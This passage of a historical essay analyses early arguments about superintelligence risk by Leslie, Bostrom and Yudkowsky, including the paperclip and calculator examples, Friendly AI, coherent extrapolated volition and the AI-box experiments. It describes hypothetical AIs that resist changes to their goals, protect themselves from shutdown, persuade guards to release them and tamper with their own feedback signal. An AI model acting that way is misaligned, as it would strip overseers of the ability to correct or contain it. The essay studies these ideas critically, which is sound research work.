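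He did not need a detailed account of any one danger, because much of his pessimism came from the doomsday argument, which he credited to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. Roughly one in ten of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, our position in its history is fairly ordinary. If it lasts for many more centuries, perhaps only one person in 10,000 will have lived when we do. Leslie took our position as evidence for early extinction, and raised his estimate of the risk over the next five centuries from 5% to 40%. (Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, would turn 5% into about 98% with these figures, so he evidently did not rely on the argument completely.)

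The doomsday argument raises the probability of extinction without identifying a cause, so it is not evidence about machines in particular. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but did not apply to our situation. He therefore had more reason than Leslie to examine the dangers one by one.

### How long before superintelligence?

Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), was a forecast. It already used "superintelligence" in its later sense, and required such an intellect to surpass people in wisdom and social skills as well as in science. A superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. By this definition, companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they do many things worse than a single person. For example, the scientific community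 cannot hold a real-time conversation.

Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power in two ways. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 connections each. If signals cross each connection 100 times a second and carry 5 bits, the total is roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. A computer would need that much power to imitate every neuron separately. The second estimate, from the 1997 version of Moravec's comparison with the retina, was only 10¹⁴ operations a second, but that would be enough only if a program could efficiently imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. The fastest computer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second.

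| Estimate of the brain's power | Increase needed from 1997 | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations a second | About 67 times | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second | About 67,000 times | 2015 | 2024 |

AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer before they could use such machines. For the software, Bostrom proposed copying the brain's learning rules, and made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand them well enough by 2012. He was encouraged by experiments on newborn ferrets in which researchers redirected visual signals to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that part became sensitive to visual features. If the cortex is mostly a general-purpose learning system, engineers have much less to copy.

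The lower hardware forecast was accurate. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ operations a second, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he wrote that he had only meant to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by that date below 50%.

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after AI reached the human level. Like Good, he thought AIs would help design better AIs, and he added that they could copy skills from one another. Once one AI had become an excellent chemist, its successors could load the same program or connection strengths, whereas every human chemist has to learn chemistry from the beginning.

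Bostrom mentioned danger only briefly, near the end, where he asked whether people would choose to build superintelligent machines. He wrote that people might see them as a threat to the survival of the species, and that it was "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee their obedience. He did not discuss how a machine might go wrong. He concluded that people would build superintelligence if they could make it safe, and would probably build it even if they couldn't. Like Vinge, he argued that each step brings profits or military advantages, so there is no natural place to stop. He also thought that some people would not object if machines gradually displaced humanity.

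### Four ways for the future to go wrong

Bostrom presented an early version of *Existential Risks* in April 2001 to a gathering organised by the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a post on the institute's website, he called his draft a "beefed-up version" of that talk.

Bostrom defined existential risk by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft affects one person, who can recover. Genocide destroys a whole people, and a thinner ozone layer affects everybody, but they can cope. An existential risk affects all of humanity and allows no recovery. Bostrom divided such risks into four classes, using "posthuman" for a society of beings whose abilities technology has greatly increased.

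| Class | What happens | Where superintelligence comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
| Crunch | Human life goes on, but people never become posthuman | Doubtful: a machine that held people back for ever would normally count as posthuman itself |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises, but it is a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable | A flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out its mistaken goals |
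| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value | A friendly superintelligence might prevent this |

Bostrom listed eleven kinds of bang, roughly in order of probability. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence above engineered plagues and asteroids, but below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He said he intended the order mainly as a basis for discussion.

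The boundary between a bang and a shriek is unclear when the catastrophe involves machines. A superintelligence that kills everyone may survive, and since it is intelligent and comes from Earth, it is debatable whether intelligent life from Earth has died out. Bostrom's definition of existential risk avoids this difficulty by also covering a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Someone who agreed with Moravec could still say that the machines would fulfil humanity's potential. Under the definition, whether that is true depends on whether what the machines do is worth anything.

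Two of Bostrom's other shrieks don't require a programming mistake. In one, a human mind copied into a computer, which Bostrom calls an upload, improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than anyone else and shapes the world to suit its own preferences. In the other, a small group controls the first superintelligence and uses it to impose the group's values on the world permanently. Better programming would not prevent this, because the machine already does exactly what its owners want.

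The whimper is close to what Moravec expected in space. People value many activities, such as play, that may not help anyone compete. If machine minds can copy themselves in an instant, those that spend resources on "hobbies" may lose out to those that don't. A society could protect the hobbyists by taxing the non-hobbyists, but it might then lose to a society without such a tax. Bostrom thought the only solution might be a singleton, a world order with a single independent agent at the top. This could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

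The wider study also gave Bostrom a reason to distinguish superintelligence from the robots of popular films. He considered it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate people in a conventional war, an idea he associated with Warwick. He suspected that films and novels make such wars seem more probable than they are, because a fight that human heroes can win makes a better story than sudden extinction. People may underestimate the risk of sudden extinction for the same reason.

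### The solar system as a calculator

Bostrom described the fourth bang in one short paragraph. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

He said that the programmers in this case "mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". The person who asked presumably wanted the answer for some further purpose, such as designing a bridge or satisfying her curiosity, and would not have wanted it if getting it meant her death. The answer was an instrumental goal for her, but it is the machine's final goal, so the machine has no reason to pursue the purpose the answer was meant to serve. Wiener's example of the couple with the monkey's paw illustrates a similar problem.

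This explains why the machine does not avoid killing her, but not why it takes the solar system, since many mathematical problems need only an ordinary computer. The machine takes everything because more matter gives it more computing power, which makes a solution quicker or more certain. This is the convergent-subgoals premise, which Bostrom used here without stating it. He also did not say that machines with quite different goals would have the same reason to take the planets.

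He referred readers to Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI 0.9* (2001) for further analysis of this example of how a superintelligence could go wrong, and cited it again for the friendly superintelligence that might prevent a whimper.

### What the comparison changed

Joy had already warned about several technologies together, but Bostrom's category made it easier to draw general conclusions. One was that people can't learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, as they usually do with dangers, because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Another was that a catastrophe can count as a risk before anyone proves it is possible. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They later learned that this was impossible, but Bostrom argued that it was a real risk at the time, because people must act on what they know.

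By this standard, superintelligence remains a risk even if nobody has shown that it is possible. But the standard is easy to meet, and it does not show how much anyone should do about a danger, which depends on the probability. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but this figure covered all causes, and he gave no separate figure for machines.

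### Paperclips

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) is mainly about superintelligence. Bostrom warned against imagining that it would be like a person. Few people are willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to rebel. It could also have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He imagined such a machine turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

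The paperclip example isolates the goal-independence premise better than the calculator does. Making paperclips doesn't seem a noble purpose, as mathematics might, yet the machine is intelligent enough to manage factories across space. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could think better than people about ethics, if ethical questions have answers that reasoning can find, but he thought its motives would depend on its designers. The paperclip machine might therefore kill everyone even if it understood exactly why that was wrong.

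However, Bostrom gave little argument for this. He wrote that such a machine "seems perfectly possible". The example would not persuade a philosopher who believes that nobody can fully understand a moral reason without feeling moved by it. Bostrom defended the premise at greater length in 2012.

He explained more carefully that the first superintelligence's original goals matter so much because nobody could count on correcting them later. The machine would probably be very powerful, since it would plan better than people and could quickly invent new technologies, including weapons able to disarm a nuclear power. Even if its owners kept it on an isolated computer, it might persuade them to release it. As evidence, he cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, in which a person played the part of the machine.

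Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence would not change its own top goal. If it wants X, it will judge any change to its goal by the effect on X, and a machine that wanted Y instead would do less to bring about X. It therefore has a reason to keep its goal. Bostrom meant this to be reassuring, since a machine that starts out friendly would remain friendly. But the argument applies equally to the paperclip machine, which he said would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter its goal. He had explicitly stated one convergent subgoal, preserving the current goal, but did not present it as one of several that most agents would share.

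Bostrom was more optimistic about stating goals, because he thought people might not have to define exactly what they want and could ask the superintelligence to work out what they meant. This has the same weakness as Good's plan to ask a docile machine how to control it, because the paperclip machine would have no reason to help. Bostrom did recognise that well-meaning programmers could make a big mistake, or bring about a false utopia that seemed desirable until something essential was permanently lost.

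### The case for hurrying

Good had written in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he did not say what would kill people without one. Bostrom argued in 2002, and again in 2003, that terrorists or armies might use advanced nanotechnology to destroy humanity before anyone had built defences against it. He thought a superintelligence could shorten this dangerous period by designing the defences quickly, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making uploads possible. Since he expected people to develop superintelligence sooner or later, he concluded that they should do so "with great care, as soon as possible".

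Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology has a 20% chance if it arrives first. In Bostrom's preferred order, superintelligence comes first and, if it goes well, removes the danger from nanotechnology, so the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both dangers, and the total risk is 20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%, or 44%.

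But the calculation assumes that the danger from superintelligence does not depend on when it arrives. If researchers used the extra years to reduce that danger from 30% to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 28%. Hurrying to build superintelligence would then be slightly riskier, and "with great care" would conflict with "as soon as possible". The argument is strongest for someone who believes that nanotechnology is both very dangerous and close, and that more time would not help researchers much in getting machines' goals right.

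Bostrom also seems to have treated nanotechnology and superintelligence differently. He thought that probably nothing could stop people from developing a technology with large commercial value. But in 2002 he argued that a coalition of states should limit the use of advanced nanotechnology until defences were ready, and should attack a country that refused to cooperate, as a last resort. If states could hold back nanotechnology for a time, they would have less need to hurry superintelligence. He did not consider that they might also be able to hold back superintelligence itself.

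### Rees's odds

The astronomer Martin Rees brought similar worries to a wider public in *Our Final Century* (2003). The subtitle of its American edition, *Our Final Hour*, lists terror, error and environmental disaster as the threats. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, reports that Rees gave humanity no better than a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century.

Bostrom set this beside the 30% chance of extinction within five centuries given in Leslie's book, and his own minimum of 25%, which he now described as a figure for this century. He found it unsettling that people who had studied the subject seemed to agree that the danger was serious. He also noticed that people who hold that view are more likely to write books about it, which is a good reason not to treat these numbers as a survey of informed opinion. They are not independent evidence about superintelligence either,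 because each combines many dangers.

### The premises in Bostrom's three papers

| Premise | 1998 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Argued for: hardware trends and brain science | Asserted, with references | Asserted, with references |
| Explosion | Argued for: AIs improve AIs and copy skills | Argued for briefly, about uploads | Argued for briefly: better hardware and source code |
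| Power | Absent | Argued for briefly, about an upload that invents new technologies | Argued for: better planning and new technologies |
| Goal independence | Absent: he left open whether machines would be safe | Asserted: people might give the machine a disastrous goal | Asserted, with the paperclip example |
| Convergent subgoals | Absent | Silently assumed: the calculator needs matter | Argued for as regards keeping a goal; otherwise silently assumed |
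| Value specification | Absent: he called control contentious | Asserted: programmers might mistake a subgoal for a top goal | Asserted, though the machine might help |
| Containment | Absent | Silently assumed: otherwise owners could confine a flawed machine | Argued for briefly: it could persuade its handlers |
| Competition | Argued for: every step pays | Argued for: bans on profitable technologies leak | Asserted: people will build it sooner or later |

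The 2003 paper contains all eight premises in some form, but its argument for acting soon depends on comparing superintelligence with other dangers. A reader could accept every premise and still reject this argument if she thought nanotechnology was a long way off.

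## Yudkowsky's Friendly AI writings, 1996–2004

When Bostrom described a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator, he referred readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American who had taught himself AI. A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had wanted a superintelligence built as soon as possible, because he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to find the right goals by itself. He gave up that belief around 2000 and began working on how to give a machine good goals.

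### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky got the idea of the Singularity from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he recalls borrowing *True Names* from a library and reading a sentence about history reaching a point where extrapolation breaks down. He thought Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published "Staring into the Singularity". In November 1996, when he was 17, he recommended the essay to "all humans on the planet Earth" in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). In the essay he tried to convey how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be, and he offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

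The word "interim" suggests how he connected intelligence with goals: if people do not know the real meaning of life, the best they can do is create a mind that can find it. A passage from the essay, which Yudkowsky (1996) quotes in *Re: Singularity-worship*, defines smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it can see as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. By this definition, a moral truth that no person could understand might be obvious to a smarter mind.

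In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that at sixteen he had made a "huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked". It led him to think that he needed only to create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way".

That position requires that a moral truth exists for intelligence to find, and that a mind that finds it will act on it. Bostrom's 2003 paperclip machine shows how a mind could find such a truth and not act on it.

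For the next few years Yudkowsky worked mainly on how to reach the singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the technologies, resources and actions this would take, and proposed an institution to carry out the plan. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. The organisation, now called MIRI, is best known for its warnings about superintelligence, but he had first proposed it as a way to reach the singularity.

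### The change of mind

By his own account, Yudkowsky acknowledged the problem when he was twenty (he turned twenty in September 1999). He asked himself what would happen if the programmers did not get an AI's goals right on the first try, and realised that a self-modifying machine with a fixed final goal would not let anybody change that goal. He had never thought himself wise enough to write commandments for an AI, so if the machine would not find the right goals unaided, it would have to be able to accept correction.

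He wrote this account several years later, and it may be tidier than what happened, but a post from the time supports it. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) reminded readers that in September 2000 he had put aside "Coding a Transhuman AI", his paper on how to build such an AI, to write a small addition about friendliness. By April 2001 the addition was 740 kilobytes, more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

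### Hard takeoff and a toll bridge

The addition grew into *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which was nearly as long as a book. The introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) describes a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

Yudkowsky expected the first superintelligence to grow out of a seed AI, a program built to understand and improve its own design. He thought a seed AI could have a sense for computer code, much as people have a sense of sight, and could combine conscious thought with fast calculation. In chess, it could combine the abilities of Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, and check a million moves while consciously considering where to put its queen. It could also take two billion steps a second, compared with about 200 for a neuron. He therefore thought the most likely outcome was a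 "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours.

Yudkowsky had a separate reason to plan for a hard takeoff. A design that is safe in a hard takeoff should also be safe in a slow one. He wanted AI designers to be cautious in the way a bridge engineer is. Someone cautiously forecasting a bridge's toll income assumes half the expected traffic, but the engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The stakes also support this caution, because a 0.1% chance of an AI that could kill six billion people is as bad, in expected deaths, as the certainty of one that kills six million.

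The bridge analogy is a good argument for preparing for a hard takeoff, but not evidence that one will happen. The list of a seed AI's advantages is some evidence, though, like Good's paragraph, it does not show how long each improvement would take.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first superintelligence would develop nanotechnology before anyone else and have nearly absolute physical power. He hoped a Friendly AI could use this power to guide humanity safely through the transition and then perhaps run a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space, which would make it impossible to harm people without their permission.

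Yudkowsky did not want his Friendly AI design to depend on locking the AI up. In 2002 he offered informal support for the premise that containment could fail. He twice played a confined AI in a typed conversation, and both times he talked his guard into releasing him. But he kept the conversations secret, as he confirmed in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002).

### A punch in the nose

Yudkowsky thought most fears about AI came from imagining it as a person. He gave the example of a man who hates technology punching a robot in the nose. Instead of hitting back, a very inexperienced AI might decide to stand somewhere else next time. An AI that knew a little about people might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself every so often.

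People feel an urge to hit back because evolution gave them one. The urge depends on complicated brain machinery that will not turn up in a program by accident. Yudkowsky kept hearing the objection that hitting back is sometimes useful, so an intelligent AI would notice this and give itself the instinct. He answered that the AI could work out when hitting back would serve its goals. Humans need ready-made reactions because neurons are slow, but an instinct might save an AI only a millisecond, and would sometimes make it hit back when doing so greatly harmed its goals.

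He explained selfishness and rebellion in the same way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved creatures put themselves at the centre of their goals. People resent low status because status among our ancestors helped decide who got food and mates. An AI would not have to suppress these traits, because nobody would have built them in. This weakens Vinge's thought experiment about the prisoner, which assumes that an AI would want to escape because a person would.

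The argument shows that an AI need not value itself for its own sake, but such an AI might still resist people's attempts to damage it or switch it off. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that controls a city's traffic needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to do its job. If somebody takes memory away, the AI has an unselfish reason to object. Omohundro later argued that self-protection arises by default for similar reasons.

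Yudkowsky called cooperation with roughly equal partners a "convergent subgoal", one that any sufficiently intelligent AI would adopt whatever its ultimate goal. Even an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity would cooperate with people until it was strong enough to do without them. The designers would have to build in any loyalty that lasted beyond that point.

### The traffic controller

An AI without any selfishness can still kill people. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI built to control traffic. Its makers want less congestion because they care about people, who like to arrive on time. If they make low congestion the AI's final goal, it may start running over pedestrians to speed up the cars. Yudkowsky stressed that such an AI would be an ordinary traffic controller that had never considered that running people over is bad, rather than a fanatic that ranks traffic above lives.

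As with Bostrom's calculator, an instrumental goal has become a final one. Yudkowsky valued an instrumental goal by what it leads to. In one of his calculations, an event with an 83% chance of bringing about something worth 14.81 is worth 12.29. If the AI learns that the chance is only 10%, the value falls to about 1.5. So when low congestion is an instrumental goal, the AI can discover that one way of achieving it defeats its purpose. The value of a final goal does not depend on its consequences, so nothing the AI learns about them can lower it.

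Yudkowsky also argued that a machine that is certain of a final goal will resist correction. In his example, an AI with three final goals does not let its programmers remove one, because its future self would then work towards only two. Bostrom gave the same reason two years later.

### Goals as guesses

Yudkowsky's solution was to make the AI uncertain about its final goals. It would treat them as hypotheses about what "Friendly" refers to, and what the programmers say as evidence. He called this "external reference semantics" because the correct goal lies outside the AI's current description of it, just as a room's temperature is separate from the thermometer's reading.

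In his example, the AI considers 100,000 possible cases, and a certain action is Friendly in 90,000 of them. Suppose also that the programmers object to 90% of unfriendly actions and mistakenly object to 0.1% of Friendly ones (these error rates are invented).

| | Cases | Programmers object | Programmers do not object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is Friendly | 90,000 | 90 | 89,910 |
| The action is unfriendly | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

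Before hearing an objection, the AI is 90% sure that the action is Friendly. After hearing one, it is only about 1% sure, because only 90 of the 9,090 objections are mistaken. Objections therefore help the AI achieve its real goal, so it wants to hear them.

Yudkowsky gave an example of a failure that Friendly AI is meant to prevent. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer, who protests that he meant something else.

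In the first version, the AI is certain of its goal. It sees that a correction would lead to fewer copies, and carries on.

The programmer then tries a second design, whose higher goal is to make him satisfied with the AI's goals. This AI accepts the correction but works out that the surest way to satisfy him is to rewire his brain. It plans to turn galaxies into brains satisfied with it.

The third AI understands that his words matter only as evidence of what a sane version of him wants, and that his latest words are probably better evidence than his earlier ones. It agrees at once to change its goal, but it transformed the American Midwest while they were talking.

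Only the fourth version asks before acting. It remembers that it has been wrong about goals before, and reasons that acting at once could be disastrous if it is wrong again, while a ten-second delay would do little harm.

The example shows that, besides being willing to accept correction, the AI has to expect that it may need correcting and know which mistakes people could not undo.

Yudkowsky recognised that the design could fail if the programmers defined it carelessly. The AI might come to value whatever signal adjusts its goals, such as the typed words "You have been Friendly", and could then type those words itself. Attaching a number to a goal and calling it a probability does not prevent this. The AI has to believe that the words are about something else, and that the programmers know about it. But it believes this at first because the programmers told it so, so they still have to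 get something right on the first try, though much less than a complete list of values.

An AI that learns enough will also stop deferring to its programmers. Once it is sure that it understands Friendliness better than they do, their objections will hardly affect it. Yudkowsky wanted this to happen eventually, because he hoped the AI would correct its programmers' moral mistakes. But an AI that was wrongly sure of itself would behave the same way, and its programmers might not be able to tell the difference.

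Part of his earlier belief remained in this hope. He thought that different teams who succeeded would all end up with much the same AI, "not a Friendly AI, but the Friendly AI". In 1996 he had expected intelligence alone to lead to the right goals, but he now thought a mind would reach them only if somebody had carefully designed it to look for them.

### What people would want

*Creating Friendly AI* said fairly little about what the AI should ultimately do. Its working assumption was that the AI would fulfil people's requests and prevent harm they had not consented to. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they were wiser.

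Yudkowsky introduced volition with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, where the diamond actually is. To extrapolate a volition, the AI would model people's minds and predict how their wishes would change in four respects.

| If people... | Yudkowsky's illustration |
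|---|---|
| Knew more | Fred would ask for box B |
| Thought faster | Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer to use three ropes and a teddy bear |
| Were more the people they wished they were | Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified |
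| Had grown up farther together | People would influence one another's views, as they do in life, rather than decide "alone in a padded cell" |

Three things make the extrapolation less reliable. "Spread" means the AI cannot predict what a person would want. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

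Wishes are coherent when many people's extrapolated volitions agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one of 60%. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but if each group's percentage were multiplied by the strength of its preference, from 0 to 1, the minority might count for 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the majority for 60 × 0.1 = 6. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something.

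Yudkowsky thought that if people's wishes did not cohere, the AI should fail visibly and harmlessly rather than force an answer. He hoped they would cohere, partly because hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so the two men's wishes add up.

Yudkowsky proposed this system only as a starting point. The extrapolated volition might replace the whole system with something better, or shut it down. On a mailing list, he added that the volition would be the same process that makes the decisions about the AI's own code, not something external that a separate AI tries to satisfy.

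The proposal depends on Yudkowsky's argument against shorter lists of rules. If human values have 245 parts and programmers manage to copy ten of them into an AI, the AI will pursue those ten and disregard the other 235. It might, for example, keep everybody safe by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky thought even this was optimistic, because people usually propose ten moral statements, which make sense only to a listener who already has human emotions. This is a much fuller argument for the value-specification premise than Bostrom had given in 2003.

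### Yudkowsky's own objections

Yudkowsky worried most that people might turn out not to be very nice. If 80% of humanity stayed selfish however wise they became, that majority might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He called this "a real possibility".

A correspondent, Christian Rovner, wanted rights that no majority could remove. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could learn about such rights only by asking people, and that if he wrote down ten himself, at least three would be wrong. He thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. If al-Qaeda terrorists were building the AI, he would want them to consult all of humanity rather than write their own morality into it, so he thought he should do the same.

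This is a good reason not to write a long moral code into the machine, but a weaker reason to leave out a minimal safeguard, such as a ban on torture. Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and choosing how to extrapolate people's wishes could affect the outcome as much as a short list of rights would.

Yudkowsky's own safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who would review the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off. But he doubted anybody could do this well. An American abolitionist of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have recoiled from interracial marriage and wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake. He thought a really good future would probably contain something that horrifies us too. The judge could recognise human extinction, but might not be able to tell moral progress from moral disaster. If the judge said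 no, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, because with many more they would be choosing the result they liked.

An AI that predicts people in enough detail might create conscious copies of them inside its predictions. Forbidding this could bias the results or stop the extrapolation from starting. Yudkowsky left this problem unsolved too, and told readers to ask him again in a year.

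Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, considered the proposal an improvement on the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines, which had used words like "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. But he objected that the proposal still discounted politics before the singularity. His objection seems fair, because although Yudkowsky hoped that including everyone would remove the motive to fight over the machine, governments may not trust a few programmers to include them.

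### Safety before speed

Yudkowsky still did not oppose superintelligence. He thought somebody would build it, and that better computers would help careless builders most. Alex_Altair's *Creating Friendly AI*, a summary of Yudkowsky's 2001 work, explains that a programmer with enough computing power may produce an AI without understanding it well, but that a Friendly AI requires understanding.

By 2004 Yudkowsky worried less about terrorists than about well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital, because the researchers were more likely to succeed first and the outcome would be the same. An AI that they trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He therefore thought the Singularity Institute had to finish before anyone else, but also had to solve the problem of the AI's goals before starting it.

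Yudkowsky thought it was harder to build a self-improving AI that reliably pursued the goal its programmers intended than to choose that goal. He was so afraid that people would neglect this problem to argue about utopia that he required a donation to the institute from anyone who wanted to argue on his mailing list about what humanity's volition would produce. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass until the singularity.

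| Premise | *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Argued for: fast hardware, and a program that can read its own code | Asserted: better computers make it easier |
| Explosion | Argued for: a seed AI improves itself | Asserted |
| Power | Argued for: the first superintelligence gets nanotechnology first | Asserted |
| Goal independence | Argued for: human motives come from evolution, not from intelligence | Asserted, with examples |
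| Convergent subgoals | Argued for as regards keeping a goal and cooperating while weak | Asserted as regards keeping a goal; otherwise silently assumed |
| Value specification | Argued for in part: one misplaced goal can kill, but a well-designed AI could learn the rest | Argued for: any short list leaves out most of what people value |
| Containment | Asserted, as a cautious assumption for designers | Denied in part: a judge could switch off a well-designed AI before its release |
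| Competition | Asserted in another form: computing power favours careless builders | Asserted in the same form |

Before 2000 Yudkowsky had in effect denied the goal-independence premise. If a machine will find the right goal by itself, nobody needs to state that goal precisely, so the value-specification premise did not matter to him.

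## Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Yudkowsky drafted in 2006, was the fullest single statement of the risk argument before 2010. Oxford University Press published it in 2008 as a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky's earlier Friendly AI writings were mostly about how to design a safe machine, but much of this chapter explains why people so easily get the subject wrong. He thought the greatest danger of AI was that people "conclude too early that they understand it".

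### Petunias and bug-eyed monsters

People usually predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position. This works because human minds are alike, and Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary reason for this. If a complicated piece of mental machinery needs ten independent genes, and half the population has each one, only 1 person in 1,024 has all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the machinery. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone comes to share it. That is why people in every known culture feel joy, fear and disgust, and show them with the same facial expressions.

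The habit misleads people when the other mind is not human. In an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, people who insisted that God can be in many places at once retold stories about him as if he could be in only one. A separate group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp and made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

Yudkowsky gave the example of old science fiction magazines that showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artist presumably never considered whether a giant insect would find women attractive. If somebody points this out, he may answer that the alien will notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it. Yudkowsky called this answer a "fallacy-at-one-remove", because an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want different tastes. People who told him in 2001 that a clever robot would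 give itself an instinct to hit back were making the same mistake.

Yudkowsky described a map of all possible minds, in which humans occupy one tiny circle and AIs could be almost anywhere else. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

The map supports the goal-independence premise by showing how much minds could differ. It does not show which minds people will build, since engineers don't pick designs at random and may prefer minds like their own. It is therefore a good reason not to assume that a machine will be kind, but not evidence that it will be hostile. Yudkowsky largely accepted this. He told readers to find one particular design whose good effects somebody could justifiably predict, instead of predicting what "AIs" would do.

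### The giant cheesecake

Yudkowsky gave the name Giant Cheesecake Fallacy to the mistake of inferring what an AI would do from what it could do. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would fill the future with giant cheesecakes only if it also wanted to. He found the fallacy in both hopes and fears about AI. Some people argue that nobody should build AI because it could wipe out humanity, while others argue that somebody should because it could invent medicines that save millions of lives. Both groups leave out what the AI would be trying to do. Warwick's forecast that machines will rule people once they are intelligent enough is a clear case of the fallacy.

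Some people told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because an AI that can rewrite its own code can remove any constraint. He replied that the ability to change one's goals does not give one a motive to change them. As an example, he said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would keep its goal for the same reason.

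An AI might still change its goal by mistake. Yudkowsky noted that engineers who design computer chips with 155 million transistors guide a program through a formal proof that the chip works. A simple checker verifies each step, so a proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten. An AI might similarly prove that each new version of itself would have the same goal, though such a proof would also preserve a badly chosen goal. He offered this approach only as a possibility worth studying.

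### Communists and camouflaged tanks

Yudkowsky divided failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the programmers misunderstand their own code, so the AI does not work as they think it does. In a philosophical failure, they build what they meant to build, but they were wrong to want it.

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism. The first communists were idealists who wrongly predicted that communism would make workers happier and better off. A machine with the goal of making people better off could learn from the evidence that the prediction was wrong and change its plans, but one with the goal of communism could learn the same facts and carry on, because its programmers had given it a means in place of an end. The same would happen with libertarianism or any other system that the programmers favoured.

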